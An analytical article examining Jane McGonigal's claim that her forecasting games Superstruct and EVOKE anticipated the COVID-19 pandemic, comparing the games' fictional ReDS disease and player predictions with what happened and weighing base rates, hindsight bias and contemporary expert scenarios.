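# Superstruct and Jane McGonigal's claim to have anticipated the COVID-19 pandemic

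## What Superstruct and EVOKE asked players to imagine

Superstruct was an online game about life in 2019. Several thousand people played it over six weeks in October and November 2008. The Institute for the Future (IFTF), a nonprofit research group in Palo Alto, California, whose members include large companies and government agencies, ran the game, and Jane McGonigal was one of its lead designers. Two years later McGonigal directed EVOKE, a World Bank game set in 2020. Superstruct's imagined future included a respiratory pandemic, and in her 2022 book *Imaginable* McGonigal argues that the two games anticipated how people behaved during COVID-19 and left players better prepared for it. A fair amount of material from 2008 to 2010 survives to show what the games contained: a video transcript, an interview with a designer, pages that players wrote, and the organisers' own totals.

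### The rules and the story

The Institute for the Future (IFTF) billed Superstruct as the first "massively multiplayer forecasting game", a phrase modelled on the online role-playing games in which thousands of people share an invented world. People would play on forums, blogs, wikis and video sites, according to the launch announcement, *SUPERSTRUCT* (2008). The game had no shared virtual world. McGonigal designed it with Kathi Vian, the head of IFTF's Ten-Year Forecast programme, and the futurist Jamais Cascio directed the scenario.

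The story opened with a fictional press release dated 22 September 2019, which IFTF posted in July 2008 and a colleague's blog copied as *Superstruct! Play the game, invent the future* (2008). In the release, an invented body called the Global Extinction Awareness System (GEAS) had finished a year-long supercomputer simulation. Based on the results, it moved humanity's "survival horizon" from "indefinite" to 2042, 23 years away. The survival horizon was the point after which GEAS's modellers expected a catastrophic collapse.

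A longer GEAS report followed in September, in the Institute for the Future's *SUPERSTRUCT: A Sneak Preview of The Final Threat* (2008). In it, no single disease, war or environmental hazard is enough to end the species. The danger comes from five overlapping crises, the "superthreats", each of which makes the others worse:

- Quarantine: declining health and pandemic disease, including the current outbreak of an illness called Respiratory Distress Syndrome, or ReDS.
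- Ravenous: the approaching collapse of the global food system.
- Power Struggle: the contest between nations over what replaces oil.
- Outlaw Planet: surveillance, civil rights and access to information in a thoroughly networked society.
- Generation Exile: a soaring number of refugees and migrants, with climate refugees alone above 250 million.

In the simulation, by the 2040s the five threats have weakened civilisation so much that one more shock, possibly a new pandemic, destroys it. The fictional report adds that "This is not fate" and that people can still avoid this outcome.

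Players played themselves, eleven years older. Egan's *Superstruct*, a guide for the gaming press, set out the steps. A player registered, wrote a profile of their future self, watched the news videos about the superthreats and adopted one superthreat. The player then told a story in any medium about living with it, looked for allies, and began "superstructing" on the game's wikis. A superstructure was a proposal for a new way of organising people against a superthreat, ideally joining groups that did not normally work together. One, The Exchange, was a system for trading favours and basic goods. Another, Jobstruct, placed players in superstructures that could use their skills.

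The game kept score in years, with each contribution adding to the survival horizon. In late October, the Institute for the Future announced in *Superstruct: Thousands Playing* that players had pushed it from 2043 to 2048. *Superstruct Strategy* (2009), the institute's set of cards on the lessons of the game, describes other rewards. Players could "rave" a story or comment they liked, but the site had no button for disapproval. Ten guides, who spent as much time as they could logged in, published weekly updates and gave out badges for collaborative talents. After play ended, ten outside specialists, including Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales and the novelist Bruce Sterling, wrote "fan letters" about their favourite superstructures and marked which hopes deserved more scrutiny.

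The years on the scoreboard measured participation and did not depend on how likely a player's stories were to come true. IFTF's advice to organisations, *How to play IFTF's Superstruct game* (2008), said "you can't really lose." It recommended playing for at least an hour a week, and preferably three, and suggested that companies test their long-term strategies by telling stories in which those strategies had succeeded and seeing how other players reacted. It also names the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as one of IFTF's members, though not as a player.

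### ReDS

The Quarantine video, which survives as a transcript on the Superstruct Wiki, gives the fullest description of the imagined pandemic. In the video, ReDS is a chronic illness with no cure that causes violent coughing fits, wasting and severe pain in the extremities. Outbreaks have become "just something we live with," and tropical and subtropical cities have suffered most. Four GEAS volunteers report from around the world, and each report ends with a challenge to the players.

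A relief team has arrived in Stockholm, where more than 15,000 people have ReDS, to open testing centres and organise support groups. It is the first such team outside the hot zones, and the volunteer there considers it badly overstretched. Players must find ways for communities to provide relief themselves. In news from Atlanta, a giant insurer will stop selling health cover to any employer with offices in the ReDS zone. The cost of long-term disability has already brought down local health insurers in Florida, Texas and Louisiana, so players must work out how to pool resources without traditional insurance.

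The Mombasa report is the most violent. Private armed forces, allegedly funded with Saudi money, are trying to quarantine the city's Nubian community, and volunteers have described similar events in New Orleans and Marseilles. Players have to think of ways to protect themselves without taking up arms.

In the last report, two Russian teams have used a cheap do-it-yourself biotechnology kit to make a treatment for ReDS. It is a bacteriophage, a virus that infects and kills bacteria. The Russian government arrested the developers when they began giving it away through open-source channels, and it has now turned up in Karachi. The players' task is to share new cures quickly without creating new dangers. The treatment also shows that ReDS is caused by a bacterium rather than a virus.

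The transcript does not say where ReDS began. Engadget's *Superthreats* (2008), a summary of the launch-day videos, comes closest, reporting that outbreaks became common first in tropical and subtropical regions and then spread to cities such as Stockholm. The GEAS report gives no country or city of origin, and neither does a wiki page from the game about an American command centre for fighting the disease. Any later account of the game that gives a more exact starting point would need another source from 2008 to support it.

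That command centre was one of the contributors' additions to the official story. On the Superstruct Wiki, they placed it at an air force base in San Antonio and staffed it with government laboratories, the military and private companies. In their account, civil rights groups sue over violations of liberty, and Human Rights Watch has reports that the command detained, tested and "disappeared" people.

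Other contributions were domestic. The Center for the Future of Museums' *My story, Part 1* (2019) reprints one player's diary, in which a household in Washington takes in a family of scientists from Ecuador, where ReDS is "much worse". The guests need health certificates showing they are free of the disease. A neighbour has so far avoided ReDS testing "on ideological grounds". Most of the entry, though, is about food: a dug-up garden, rabbit hutches, a tank of tilapia in the basement. (The reprint dates the original to October 2010, presumably a slip for 2008, when the game ran.) The centre's Elizabeth Merritt later told Blooloop, a trade publication for visitor attractions, that museums in the game had to work within government limits on how many people could gather in one place. Her recollection is weaker evidence than the diary, because she was speaking years later, after COVID-19 had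 made such limits familiar. Neither the Quarantine video nor the GEAS report mentions them, though they may have come from the museums' own part of the game, where players devised new models of visiting.

### Scenario or forecast

People who study the future distinguish scenarios from forecasts, but Superstruct's publicity tended to conflate them. A scenario is a possible future for people to think through, with no probability attached. A forecast is a statement about the future precise enough to score later, ideally with a date and a probability.

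About a week after launch, Cascio told io9 in *Join a Mass Experiment in Futurist Speculation with the Game "Superstruct"* that "we are not doing prediction, here." Cascio said the game's world did not represent what the designers or IFTF thought 2019 would look like. Players were meant to explore that world and decide whether they wanted to end up there. Cascio said the world was also grim for dramatic reasons, because adventure films start with the bad news and the team had agreed early on that players should feel terror first and then hope. The film *Children of Men* influenced how Cascio thought this exhausted 2019 should look.

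The Institute for the Future's *Massively Multiplayer Forecasting Games* (2008), a general account of the format, makes a stronger claim. It says these games are built from events and trends that come from the institute's forecasting research and are "likely to develop in the next 10 to 25 years." Someone could hold both positions by believing that pandemics and food crises are likely in general without predicting the particular version in the videos. But "likely" is at least a loose claim about probability, and Cascio's disclaimer rules out any such claim about the specific world of 2019. None of this launch material estimates the probability of a pandemic numerically.

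The same interview contains the only indication of how players divided among the five superthreats. Everyone had to choose one to focus on, and Cascio's early impression was that Outlaw Planet "seems to be most popular". He said this was perhaps because it was the least depressing, since hacking and spam would make life annoying while the other four threats would make it miserable. The totals the organisers published later do not separate the superthreats, so the number of people who spent their six weeks on ReDS is unknown. It was probably a minority, since there were five threats to choose from and Outlaw Planet was the early favourite.

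### How many played, and what IFTF made of it

Dark Optimism's *Superstruct* (2008), a post by the guide for the Power Struggle superthreat, gives figures from two days after the game closed on 17 November. Almost 7,000 players had registered, and the site had received over 50,000 visitors. Players had told over 1,250 stories and created over 500 superstructures. IFTF's *SUPERSTRUCT: Welcome back, Super-Empowered Hopeful Individuals!* (2009) gives similar totals, with a community of "more than 7000" and more than 1,000 stories, 500 discussions and 500 superstructures. Accounts from 2022 put the number of players at nearly 10,000, well above the 2008 and 2009 figures.

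Superstruct's 7,000 registered players posted roughly 1,250 stories by the official count, so at least four in five players posted none of them. Some will have joined discussions or superstructures instead, or written on blogs elsewhere. But the minimum IFTF asked for was a simple profile of the player's life in 2019, and many players may have done little more. Only the smaller group that imagined living through ReDS in some detail is relevant to the claim that the game prepared people for a pandemic.

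IFTF spent the months after the game analysing what players had written to answer the question "What is the next major evolutionary phase for human organization?" It published the answers in its *2009 Ten-Year Forecast* (2009), which included five "ecologies", maps of how players' superstructures might link up into future institutions. The Appleseed ecology grew from a game about urban farming. Natural Currency tied money to environmental measures, Community Works copied local solutions across large systems, the Open Fab Initiative put small-scale manufacturing tools into distressed communities, and Quantum Governance was about helping citizens make sense of a complicated world. None of the ecologies is about disease. Neither are the five longer essays that IFTF published alongside them, which deal with governance, networked citizens, geoengineering, the merging of physical and digital life,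 and animal cognition.

The other part was a list of seven strategies for organisations. IFTF explained them on cards, drawing its evidence largely from how people behaved on the website. "Evolvability" meant letting members rebuild the platform they are using. The example was a small group who asked for the game's database and in a week built their own site, which worked better. About one player in a hundred moved to it. "Reverse scarcity" meant rewarding people with things that need not run out, such as reputation. Badges in the game were supposed to be unlimited, but ten guides could not hand them out fast enough to thousands of people, so players formed a superstructure to award their own. "Playtests" were cheap early experiments, illustrated by players' attempt to relay three objects from the east coast of the United States to the west without any postal service. The players failed,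 and IFTF admitted that it had made a related mistake by spending most of its budget on tools before inviting anyone to use them.

The remaining four strategies were "extreme scale", which combines very small contributions with very large institutions; "ambient collaboration", in which people leave visible signals so that others can find and join them; "amplified optimism", which links hopeful individuals to organisations with more reach; and "adaptive emotions", which uses awe and appreciation to encourage cooperation. The cards mention pandemics in passing, as an example of a problem that citizens were organising to tackle. In 2009 IFTF was interested in how strangers collaborate online, and its main published findings were not about how people behave in an epidemic.

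### EVOKE

The World Bank Institute, the bank's training arm, launched EVOKE on 3 March 2010, with McGonigal as creative director. The project answered a request from African universities, which wanted to engage students in real problems and encourage entrepreneurship. In the launch release, the World Bank (2010) described it as a game to get young people, especially in Africa, working on "hunger, poverty, disease, conflict, climate change" and other social problems. The game's story director, Kiyash Monsef, said players were "preparing for the future."

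*A Parallel World for the World Bank* (Waddington, 2013), by an education researcher at Concordia University in Montreal, is the most detailed independent account of EVOKE. Each week for ten weeks, players read an episode of a comic set in 2020 about a secretive network of problem-solvers. They looked into the issues it raised and took on a mission in three parts: learn, act and imagine. In the first episode, Tokyo is down to its last month of rice, and the network agrees to feed the city in exchange for half the profits. Players then read tips on innovation, followed a real social entrepreneur online, and wrote a blog post about where they would be in 2020 when the call for help came. They could earn credit for the week by completing any one of the three parts, so they did not have to do the imagining.

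Waddington lists the themes of EVOKE's ten weekly episodes. The first was social innovation and the last was what should become of EVOKE itself. The others were food security, water shortages, sustainable power, the future of money, women's empowerment, indigenous knowledge, "urban resilience" and "crisis networking". No episode had a pandemic as its theme, but the word appears in the recorded message that opened the game, between poverty and education in a list of the "real problems" players would tackle. Cholera, which spreads mainly through contaminated water, appears in the fourth episode, on water. Floods have brought London to the edge of an epidemic, and one of the heroes presses a supplier to donate water purifiers as a way to win the market.

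EVOKE far exceeded its targets for registered and active players. The World Bank's *EVOKE Reflections* reports 19,324 registered players from over 150 countries, where the team had expected 6,875, and 4,693 active players, where it had expected 700. Players wrote over 23,500 blog posts, about five for every active player, which suggests steadier involvement than Superstruct's story count does. The bank gave certificates to the 223 players who completed all the missions. Waddington found that number unimpressive for a $500,000 project, since a certificate took only one small task a week, and also pointed out that the team had not clearly defined "active".

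These sources do not show how large a part pandemics played in EVOKE. No week's theme named one, but a disease outbreak could have come up under "urban resilience" or "crisis networking", and Waddington recounts the plots of only two episodes. Some players may well have imagined a pandemic in 2020 unprompted, but the World Bank did not sort the 23,500 posts by subject. Superstruct gave a fifth of its structure to a named disease, with symptoms and a video, whereas the evidence for EVOKE is limited to one word in the opening message and a cholera threat in a flooded city.

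## McGonigal's case that the games anticipated COVID-19

McGonigal remembers the pandemic as a much larger part of EVOKE than a mention in the opening message. In March 2022, the month *Imaginable* came out, she told Ferriss (2022, *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*) that the game's story began with a respiratory pandemic and went on to conspiracy theories and historic wildfires. She described this as "essentially everything that we actually lived through in 2020."

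McGonigal readily says that public health experts knew a pandemic was coming. Her argument for the games' accuracy is mostly that players foresaw how the public would behave once it came, including behaviour that surprised some of those experts.

### The behaviours

RISE, a US healthcare conference organiser, quotes the central passage from the introduction to *Imaginable*: "During the real pandemic, people did what our players predicted they would do". McGonigal writes that they held large weddings against the rules, went to nightclubs when told to stay at home, attended services after testing positive and went to funerals with symptoms. RISE links the passage to Superstruct and adds that the game's data showed young single people still going to parties, even illegal ones.

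The organisers asked players to imagine being ordered to isolate for two weeks and to say what would make them break the order. McGonigal told Carroll, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Mindscape*, that the most common answer in 2008 was religious worship, because it was so fundamental to people's sense of purpose. She pointed to early outbreaks around worship in Italy, Korea and the United States, and to American congregations that fought the shutdowns on First Amendment grounds. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, she recalled other players saying they would have to go to work unless the government paid them to stay at home. She does not say how many players named worship.

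By McGonigal's account, the organisers sent masks to players and asked them to wear one to work, to parties and on public transport. Players found the masks physically hard to get used to and disliked not seeing each other's faces. She concluded that people would resist masks wherever they had not grown up with them, even if the advice to wear them was sensible.

Mothers asked who would look after the children if schools closed, and whether they would have to stop working. McGonigal told Carroll that mothers raise this in nearly every scenario, including oil crises in which the school buses stop running. She thinks the number of women who left their jobs during COVID-19 bears out their worry.

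She also remembers a player from upstate New York who knew about long-lasting Lyme disease and the doctors who dismissed it, and who expected the imaginary pandemic to have long forms too. McGonigal counts this as a correct prediction of what happened with COVID-19, though she does not say which game it came from. If it was Superstruct, the organisers had supplied part of the prediction, since ReDS was a chronic illness from the start.

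In another example, Superstruct's organisers announced, as a twist in the story, that the government would give no money to people who were ill or isolating. Players responded by campaigning for the illness to be recognised as a disability and for relatives to be paid for caring. McGonigal says that some of this also happened during COVID-19.

She adds that in EVOKE several crises struck together. A group called Citizen X spread misinformation and conspiracy theories during the pandemic, and climate change brought wildfires to the American West Coast. Fordham Now, from her undergraduate university, adds the collapse of an ageing power grid in severe weather. After the host of The Jordan Harbinger Show described Shanghai residents growing food on rooftops and balconies in lockdown, she recalled that the game had shown people in Japan doing the same. That detail fits the surviving first episode,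 about Tokyo's food supply, but the pandemic is harder to place among the ten weekly themes.

McGonigal does not always credit the same game with the same finding:

| What players foretold, by her account | Game she credits |
|---|---|
| Breaking quarantine for worship | Superstruct, to Carroll; EVOKE, to Ferriss |
| Breaking it for weddings and funerals | Superstruct, in the book as RISE presents it; EVOKE, to Ferriss |
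| Going to nightclubs and parties | Superstruct, in the book as RISE presents it |
| Discomfort with masks | Superstruct, which she calls "Quarantine" when speaking to Ferriss |
| Mothers unable to work when schools close | EVOKE, to Ferriss; nearly every scenario, to Carroll |
| Pandemic, wildfires and online conspiracy theories together | EVOKE, to Ferriss |

Some of this may just be loose talk about two similar projects, and players of both games could have given the same answers. But it makes the claims harder to check, because anyone looking for the original comments about worship would not know whether to search posts from 2008 or 2010.

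### "Started in China" and "predicted COVID"

Articles about the book often say that the imagined disease came from China. RISE describes the disease in Superstruct as "a fictional respiratory virus originating in China". In the Vox interview *How to future-proof your life from pandemics and other threats*, Samuel (2022) writes that EVOKE's pandemic "originates in China in 2020". McGonigal has said much the same herself. She told Ferriss that EVOKE's pandemic "started in China", and she used the same phrase about the 2008 and 2010 games together in Fast Company Middle East's *This game designer predicted COVID 10 years ago. Here’s what’s coming next*.

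Neither half of RISE's description fits Superstruct's surviving launch material, which names no country of origin and makes ReDS a bacterial disease.

The boldest claims that McGonigal predicted COVID-19 come from other people. Ferriss put "How She Predicted COVID in 2010" in the title of his episode, and Harbinger told listeners that she "predicted the pandemic we're just crawling out of now". *Imaginable*, a page from her speakers' agency, Leigh Bureau, calls the games' forecasts "shockingly accurate". Futureproof, another podcast, says they predicted human behaviour "in precise detail". The blurb for TED's *How to predict the future with Jane McGonigal* says more cautiously that she "wasn't literally predicting the 2020 pandemic" but "got eerily close".

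McGonigal herself uses the word "predicted." In KQED's *Harnessing the Power of Future-forecasting to Help Invent a Better World*, she said, "We'd predicted so much of this for a long time," explaining why headlines that called the pandemic "unimaginable" exasperated her. She told Harbinger, "I got lucky. I predicted a bunch of things that actually happened." But when Behavioral Scientist's interviewer asked how she forecasts the future, she corrected the singular to "futures" and said, "We're not trying to predict a singular future." Taken together, in these remarks McGonigal claims that many things in the games later happened, which is a much weaker claim than having said in 2010 that a pandemic would arrive in 2020.

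### Why ask players

McGonigal's case for trusting ordinary people starts with a weakness in computer models of epidemics. A modeller enters how contagious the virus is and how many people will keep socialising or going to work, and the program calculates how many will fall ill or die. She told Carroll that the results are fine if the assumptions are correct, but she thought the assumptions about behaviour were the ones that failed during COVID-19. People with positive tests went to church, people without sick pay went to work, and many refused masks.

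Her games replace those assumptions with answers from thousands of people about what they would do, feel and need. "People are the algorithms in these social simulations," she said. Players need to know about their own lives, not epidemiology, and a parent or a regular churchgoer may notice a problem that a specialist misses. Researchers then look for patterns in the posts, run surveys and interview players whose answers seem odd. McGonigal also likes to assign some players to be "griefers", gamers' slang for people who spoil things for others. They try to wreck everyone else's solutions to show the organisers what opposition might look like.

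Carroll asked whether players describe themselves honestly or present themselves as nicer than they are. McGonigal replied that she focuses on values and needs, which people can predict fairly well. For example, she said most people already know whether they would parachute from a plane for fun, and she is certain she would not. She would not trust the method with ten or twenty players, but she thinks a thousand or more are varied enough for their answers to reflect what a society does.

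In 2021 McGonigal interviewed 150 former players in depth to check whether they had done in 2020 what they once imagined doing. She concluded that "people in general, did what our players said they would do."

McGonigal acknowledged that imagining an action may make a person more likely to take it. Players of World Without Oil, a 2007 game about an oil shortage, told her that when fuel prices rose the following year, they did things they had imagined doing. She allowed that this "may have been" only priming. If so, players who act as they predicted have not necessarily shown foresight. Her larger claim, though, is about the millions who never played, whose behaviour priming cannot explain. Interviews with 150 players provide little evidence about those millions, so to support that claim she has to compare what players wrote with what the public later did.

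### Where the scenarios came from

McGonigal claims no special gift for choosing the right crises, telling Ferriss, "You don't have to be a genius, you just have to pay attention." She said one of the biggest influences on both games was the World Economic Forum's report on global risks, which she remembers as new at the time. In it, business and government leaders said what worried them most, how likely they thought it was and which dangers other people underrated.

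In *Imaginable* she divides this raw material into "future forces" and "signals of change". Future forces are large, slow drivers of change that experts can see well in advance, such as extreme heat. They need not be bad, and she counts universal basic income as one. Signals of change are particular things already happening, often small or strange. The examples she gave KQED included a "No Drone Zone" sign in a park and a restaurant with no prices on its menu. A designer uses the forces to choose what to write about and the signals to add realistic details.

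A scenario that McGonigal was about to run in March 2022 shows how forces and signals fit together. It concerned alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat and other animal products that can follow a tick bite. The force was a warming climate, which helps ticks spread. The signals included ticks in New York City's parks and on Californian beaches, where people had not had to worry about them before. In the world she built from these, one person in ten has the allergy, there is a run on EpiPens, the injectors that treat severe reactions, and a conspiracy theory blames a secret society of militant vegans called The Alpha Gals. Some of this may look prophetic in ten years, and she could say where each piece came from.

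Signals can also help people notice a crisis once it has begun. "Wuhan was a signal. And then Italy was a signal," McGonigal told Samuel, and New York City was the next. She said most people treated each outbreak as an isolated event, whereas someone who already had pandemics in mind would have seen the pattern sooner. This claim is about reacting quickly in early 2020 and does not depend on anyone having foreseen the outbreak in 2008.

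### What she says the games missed

When Carroll asked what had surprised her, McGonigal said that neither she nor the players, as far as she could recall, had expected people in power to play down the danger or give up on it. She said they also had not expected so many people to carry on as normal, which she called a "global shrug". In the games, she said, "People accepted the crisis aspect and went with that". The format may partly explain this, since a person who joins a game about surviving a pandemic has already agreed to treat the pandemic as real.

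She does not regard such misses as fatal, because accuracy is not her main aim. In the book's introduction, McGonigal (2022) cites a maxim from Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), that it matters more to be imaginative and insightful than to be completely right. She still wants scenarios to be plausible so that they are useful. But if the most likely future is a catastrophe, she would rather people change it than be right about it. She told Harbinger that one of the book's scenarios, a ten-year winter caused by a botched attempt to cool the planet, "will almost certainly not happen". It is meant to get readers used to the idea of living differently.

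This makes the games' accuracy a bonus in her scheme. It also makes the scheme hard to fault for inaccuracy, since scenarios that come true show foresight and the others may still have stretched somebody's imagination.

### What she would have governments do

McGonigal told Samuel that until 2020 she thought the main purpose of these games was to make players more flexible in how they thought about the world. COVID-19 persuaded her that the players' answers could also be useful to officials. She now wants to warn policymakers about the main obstacles to a policy and the conspiracy theories they are likely to face, so that they can prepare responses. For instance, a health department that knew about the worship finding could have talked to congregations before closing their buildings.

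Samuel pointed out that governments already run pandemic exercises with experts and officials. McGonigal doubted that anyone in those exercises has the authority to act on the results. She sees a game played by the public as "a rehearsal for demanding action" that pressures politicians and gives them permission to spend money on a danger that has not arrived. She told Harbinger that if everyone had been simulating pandemics in 2009 and 2010, people "might have demanded more readiness."

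That would take far more players than the 20,000 or so who joined her largest game. She mentioned 200,000 or 2 million players to Samuel, and 20 million in the Fast Company Middle East interview. She would also like every high school and college to teach the skill. IFTF has been helping a project called California 100 develop scenarios for the state's next century that students can work with.

McGonigal knew of no significant source of funding for simulations on this scale, and called her hopes "very optimistic". She had worked for government bodies and technology companies in the middle of her career but came to prefer games for the public, partly because clients found it so hard to act on distant risks. She told Behavioral Scientist that she didn't know "that there is a capacity to change policy" from this kind of work yet.

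## Whether the match with COVID-19 shows skill at forecasting

Officials would have good reason to plan around players' answers if such answers had often turned out right. To argue that they have, McGonigal claims both that the games predicted a pandemic and that players predicted how people would behave in one. These claims need different evidence, because players could have been right about behaviour even if choosing a pandemic took no foresight. McGonigal herself relies mainly on the claim about behaviour.

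### ReDS beside COVID-19

| | ReDS in Superstruct | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Already widespread by autumn 2019 | First known cases in December 2019 |
| Cause | A bacterium | A coronavirus |
| Course | Chronic and incurable, with coughing fits, wasting and pain in the extremities | Usually over within weeks; fatal for some, long-lasting for a minority |
| Geography | Worst in tropical and subtropical cities; no stated origin | First identified in Wuhan; severe early outbreaks in northern Italy and New York |
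| Medical response | A treatment that two Russian teams made with a cheap kit | Vaccines from large companies within a year, often with public money |
| Social effects | Health insurers collapse; private armies try to quarantine an ethnic group | Governments close schools, workplaces and places of worship; people fight over masks and vaccines |

The video's transcript on the Superstruct Wiki describes overstretched testing centres, disabled workers and the armed quarantine of a minority, which have counterparts in COVID-19's queues for tests, long-term illness and attacks on people of Asian descent. But the disease in the video is bacterial and causes a lingering cough and wasting, which makes it closer to tuberculosis than to COVID-19. A planner who took the video literally in 2008 would have worried about antibiotics and disability insurance, and probably not about ventilators or how quickly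 a company could make a vaccine.

The date is the most striking match but probably the least meaningful. IFTF presumably chose 2019 because its Ten-Year Forecast programme looks about ten years ahead. In the story, ReDS was also an old problem by 2019, since the Russian teams had developed their treatment the year before. An epidemic that began in 2014 or 2017 would have fitted the story at least as well as one that began in December 2019.

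A count of hits and misses also has to include the other four superthreats. For Ravenous, Engadget described a broken food supply chain, civil unrest and "exponential price hikes". Hundreds of millions of people were undernourished in 2019, but the global food system had not collapsed. In Power Struggle, China, Brazil and Russia backed biofuels while the United States and Europe built wind and solar power. By 2019 China had actually installed more wind and solar capacity than any other country, and oil was still the world's largest source of energy.

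In the Generation Exile scenario, there were more than 250 million climate refugees. At the end of 2019, the UN refugee agency counted 79.5 million people displaced by conflict and persecution. Weather and other disasters displaced roughly 25 million during the year, mostly within their own countries. Outlaw Planet was closer to what happened, since arguments over surveillance and control of information did grow through the 2010s, but they were already under way in 2008 and the theme was so broad that some match was likely. In the Institute for the Future's fictional GEAS report, red squirrels also died out in 2015, which did not happen.

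Cascio had said that the designers were not making predictions, so it would be unfair to count these as failed predictions, and the pandemic should not count as a successful one either.

### The chance of a pandemic anyway

A writer with no special knowledge would still have had a fair chance of being right about a pandemic. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957 and 1968. That makes three in the 90 years to 2008, or one every 30 years on average. If pandemics arrive independently of each other at that steady rate, the chance of none in eleven years is e^(−11/30), or about 69%. The chance of at least one is therefore:

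1 − e^(−11/30) ≈ 0.31, or 31%

Three events are a small sample for estimating a rate. Adding the milder "Russian flu" of 1977 raises the estimated chance to 39%, and adding other diseases, such as HIV, would raise it further. The chance for any single year, such as 2020 in EVOKE, is only about 3%, so a match on the year looks impressive.

The eleven years after Superstruct did include a pandemic, H1N1 swine flu, which the World Health Organization declared in June 2009, seven months after the game closed. Few people mention it as a success for Superstruct, presumably because it turned out to be mild. The first known cases of COVID-19 came just after the eleven years ended.

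Foreseeing something with a 31% chance could still show skill, but only if designers without that skill would have been less likely to include a pandemic. A likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability that IFTF would put a pandemic in its game if it could tell, better than the base rate allows, that one was coming, divided by the probability that it would do so if it could not.

Suppose designers with such foresight would include a pandemic 95% of the time, and designers without it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who initially saw a 10% chance that IFTF had this foresight should raise that estimate to about 12%. If designers without foresight would include a pandemic only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 19, and the same person should raise the estimate to about 68%.

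These percentages are only illustrative, but the situation in 2008 was much closer to the first case. SARS had spread to several continents in 2003, and a National Academies volume on the outbreak reprinted "Are we ready for pandemic influenza?", an article by the virologists Richard Webby and Robert Webster. The Institute for the Future returned to the theme with a forecast called "Anticipatory Quarantines" on its 2010 health map, although by then swine flu had given everyone a reason to think about pandemics.

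The best comparison is *Global Trends 2025*, a long-range report for policymakers by the US National Intelligence Council, released on 20 November 2008, three days after the game closed (ODNI, 2008). One page describes a possible pandemic of a new respiratory illness. The council's analysts thought bird flu was a likely cause but also named the SARS coronavirus. They expected the disease to emerge where people live close to livestock, "such as many areas of China and Southeast Asia". Poor monitoring would delay its discovery, travellers with mild or no symptoms would carry it abroad despite travel restrictions, and new waves would follow every few months.

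All of that fits COVID-19 better than ReDS does. The analysts' worst case does not, because it had tens of millions of Americans dying, while COVID-19 killed a little over one million. They gave no probability of a pandemic, and the council's chairman wrote that the report was not "an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". It still gained a reputation for having predicted the pandemic. Shorenstein APARC's *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report*, from the Stanford research centre where the chairman now works, describes the report as having "warned of a coronavirus pandemic".

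Two very different organisations wrote about a respiratory pandemic in the same autumn, which suggests that the idea was widespread. McGonigal's own account is consistent with this, since she credits expert warnings for her choice of crises.

### What players wrote before 2020

Predicting how people would behave would be a greater achievement. To score such a forecast, a researcher would need the question as players saw it, the number who answered and a count of each answer, all recorded before 2020. McGonigal recalls that worship came first, which implies that somebody ranked the answers, but she gives no numbers.

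IFTF's main results from 2009 were about how people organise, so they do not fill the gap. Yet according to Behavioral Scientist, McGonigal believed at the time that her most important findings were about when people would socialise despite the risk to their health. If so, IFTF gave those findings little prominence.

RISE reports that McGonigal's main question was when people would resist quarantine, but that question is not among the four challenges in the Quarantine video. The organisers may have asked players this later in the game, on a forum or in a weekly update.

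The answers may well survive. After the game, the Institute for the Future put up a page, *Explore the World of Superstruct*, that directed readers to an archive of the game and to the players' wiki. A count made today from dated posts would be nearly as good as one made in 2008, provided it included the wrong guesses as well as the right ones.

Without such a count, the claim depends on memory, and studies have found that people often misremember their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias,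 and honest people are as prone to it as anyone. It could affect McGonigal's memory of the answers and the memories of players she interviewed in 2021.

Recalling mainly the guesses that came true could mislead even someone who remembered those posts perfectly. Suppose the Superstruct stories contained 500 separate guesses about how people would behave in a pandemic, and one in ten came true by chance. There would be 50 correct guesses, enough to fill a book chapter, and 450 wrong ones that nobody had reason to remember.

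McGonigal volunteers one large miss, the "global shrug" of people who carried on as normal. This is awkward for her case because going to parties and weddings during an outbreak is a form of carrying on as normal. Players could have foreseen these individual acts and still been surprised by how common they were, but that would mean they misjudged the scale, which is what a health department most needs to know.

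Earlier epidemics had shown much of the behaviour on her list. In 1918 American cities closed churches and schools, and some congregations defied the orders. San Francisco had an Anti-Mask League by January 1919. When SARS reached Toronto in 2003, it spread through a Catholic prayer community and among mourners at a funeral home, and officials quarantined a company's staff after an infected colleague came to work. These examples involving worship, funerals, work and masks were on public record at least five years before Superstruct. Because planners forget history, players may still have helped by raising them again.

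Most of the remembered answers are also too vague to score. In a country of 300 million people, some will certainly go to church during a quarantine, so correctly predicting that "some people will break the rules" is almost no evidence of forecasting skill. A forecast that a third of weekly churchgoers would attend during a two-week order would be a better test, because it could easily be wrong.

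### Whether experts missed the social side

Defenders of the games can reply that experts wrote about pathogens and borders while players wrote about weddings and childcare. *Global Trends 2025* gives them some support. Its page on pandemics covers disease monitoring, travel and damage to infrastructure, but not churches, school closures or masks. The council later admitted a similar weakness. Code and Dagger's *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift* quotes the council's later report, *Global Trends 2040*, as saying that the earlier editions "imagined scenarios with a pandemic, but we lacked a full picture".

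The reply is weaker against *The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2017), a scenario from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security for training public health communicators. Its invented disease, SPARS, is caused by a new coronavirus that comes to light in October 2025, after three deaths linked to a church in Minnesota. People can spread it before they have symptoms. Its estimated fatality rate starts at 4.7% and falls to 0.6% as doctors learn about the mild cases.

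Nearly everything else in the scenario is about how people react. Infected people go out over Thanksgiving and Black Friday. The government authorises a drug for emergency use, and a large trial then finds it does little. A video of a small boy vomiting after a dose spreads faster than officials can answer it. A vaccine arrives about nine months into the outbreak, and four separate groups of opponents join forces online, complaining of rushed testing and unknown long-term effects. People quarrel over who should get the vaccine first and whether poor countries will get it at all.

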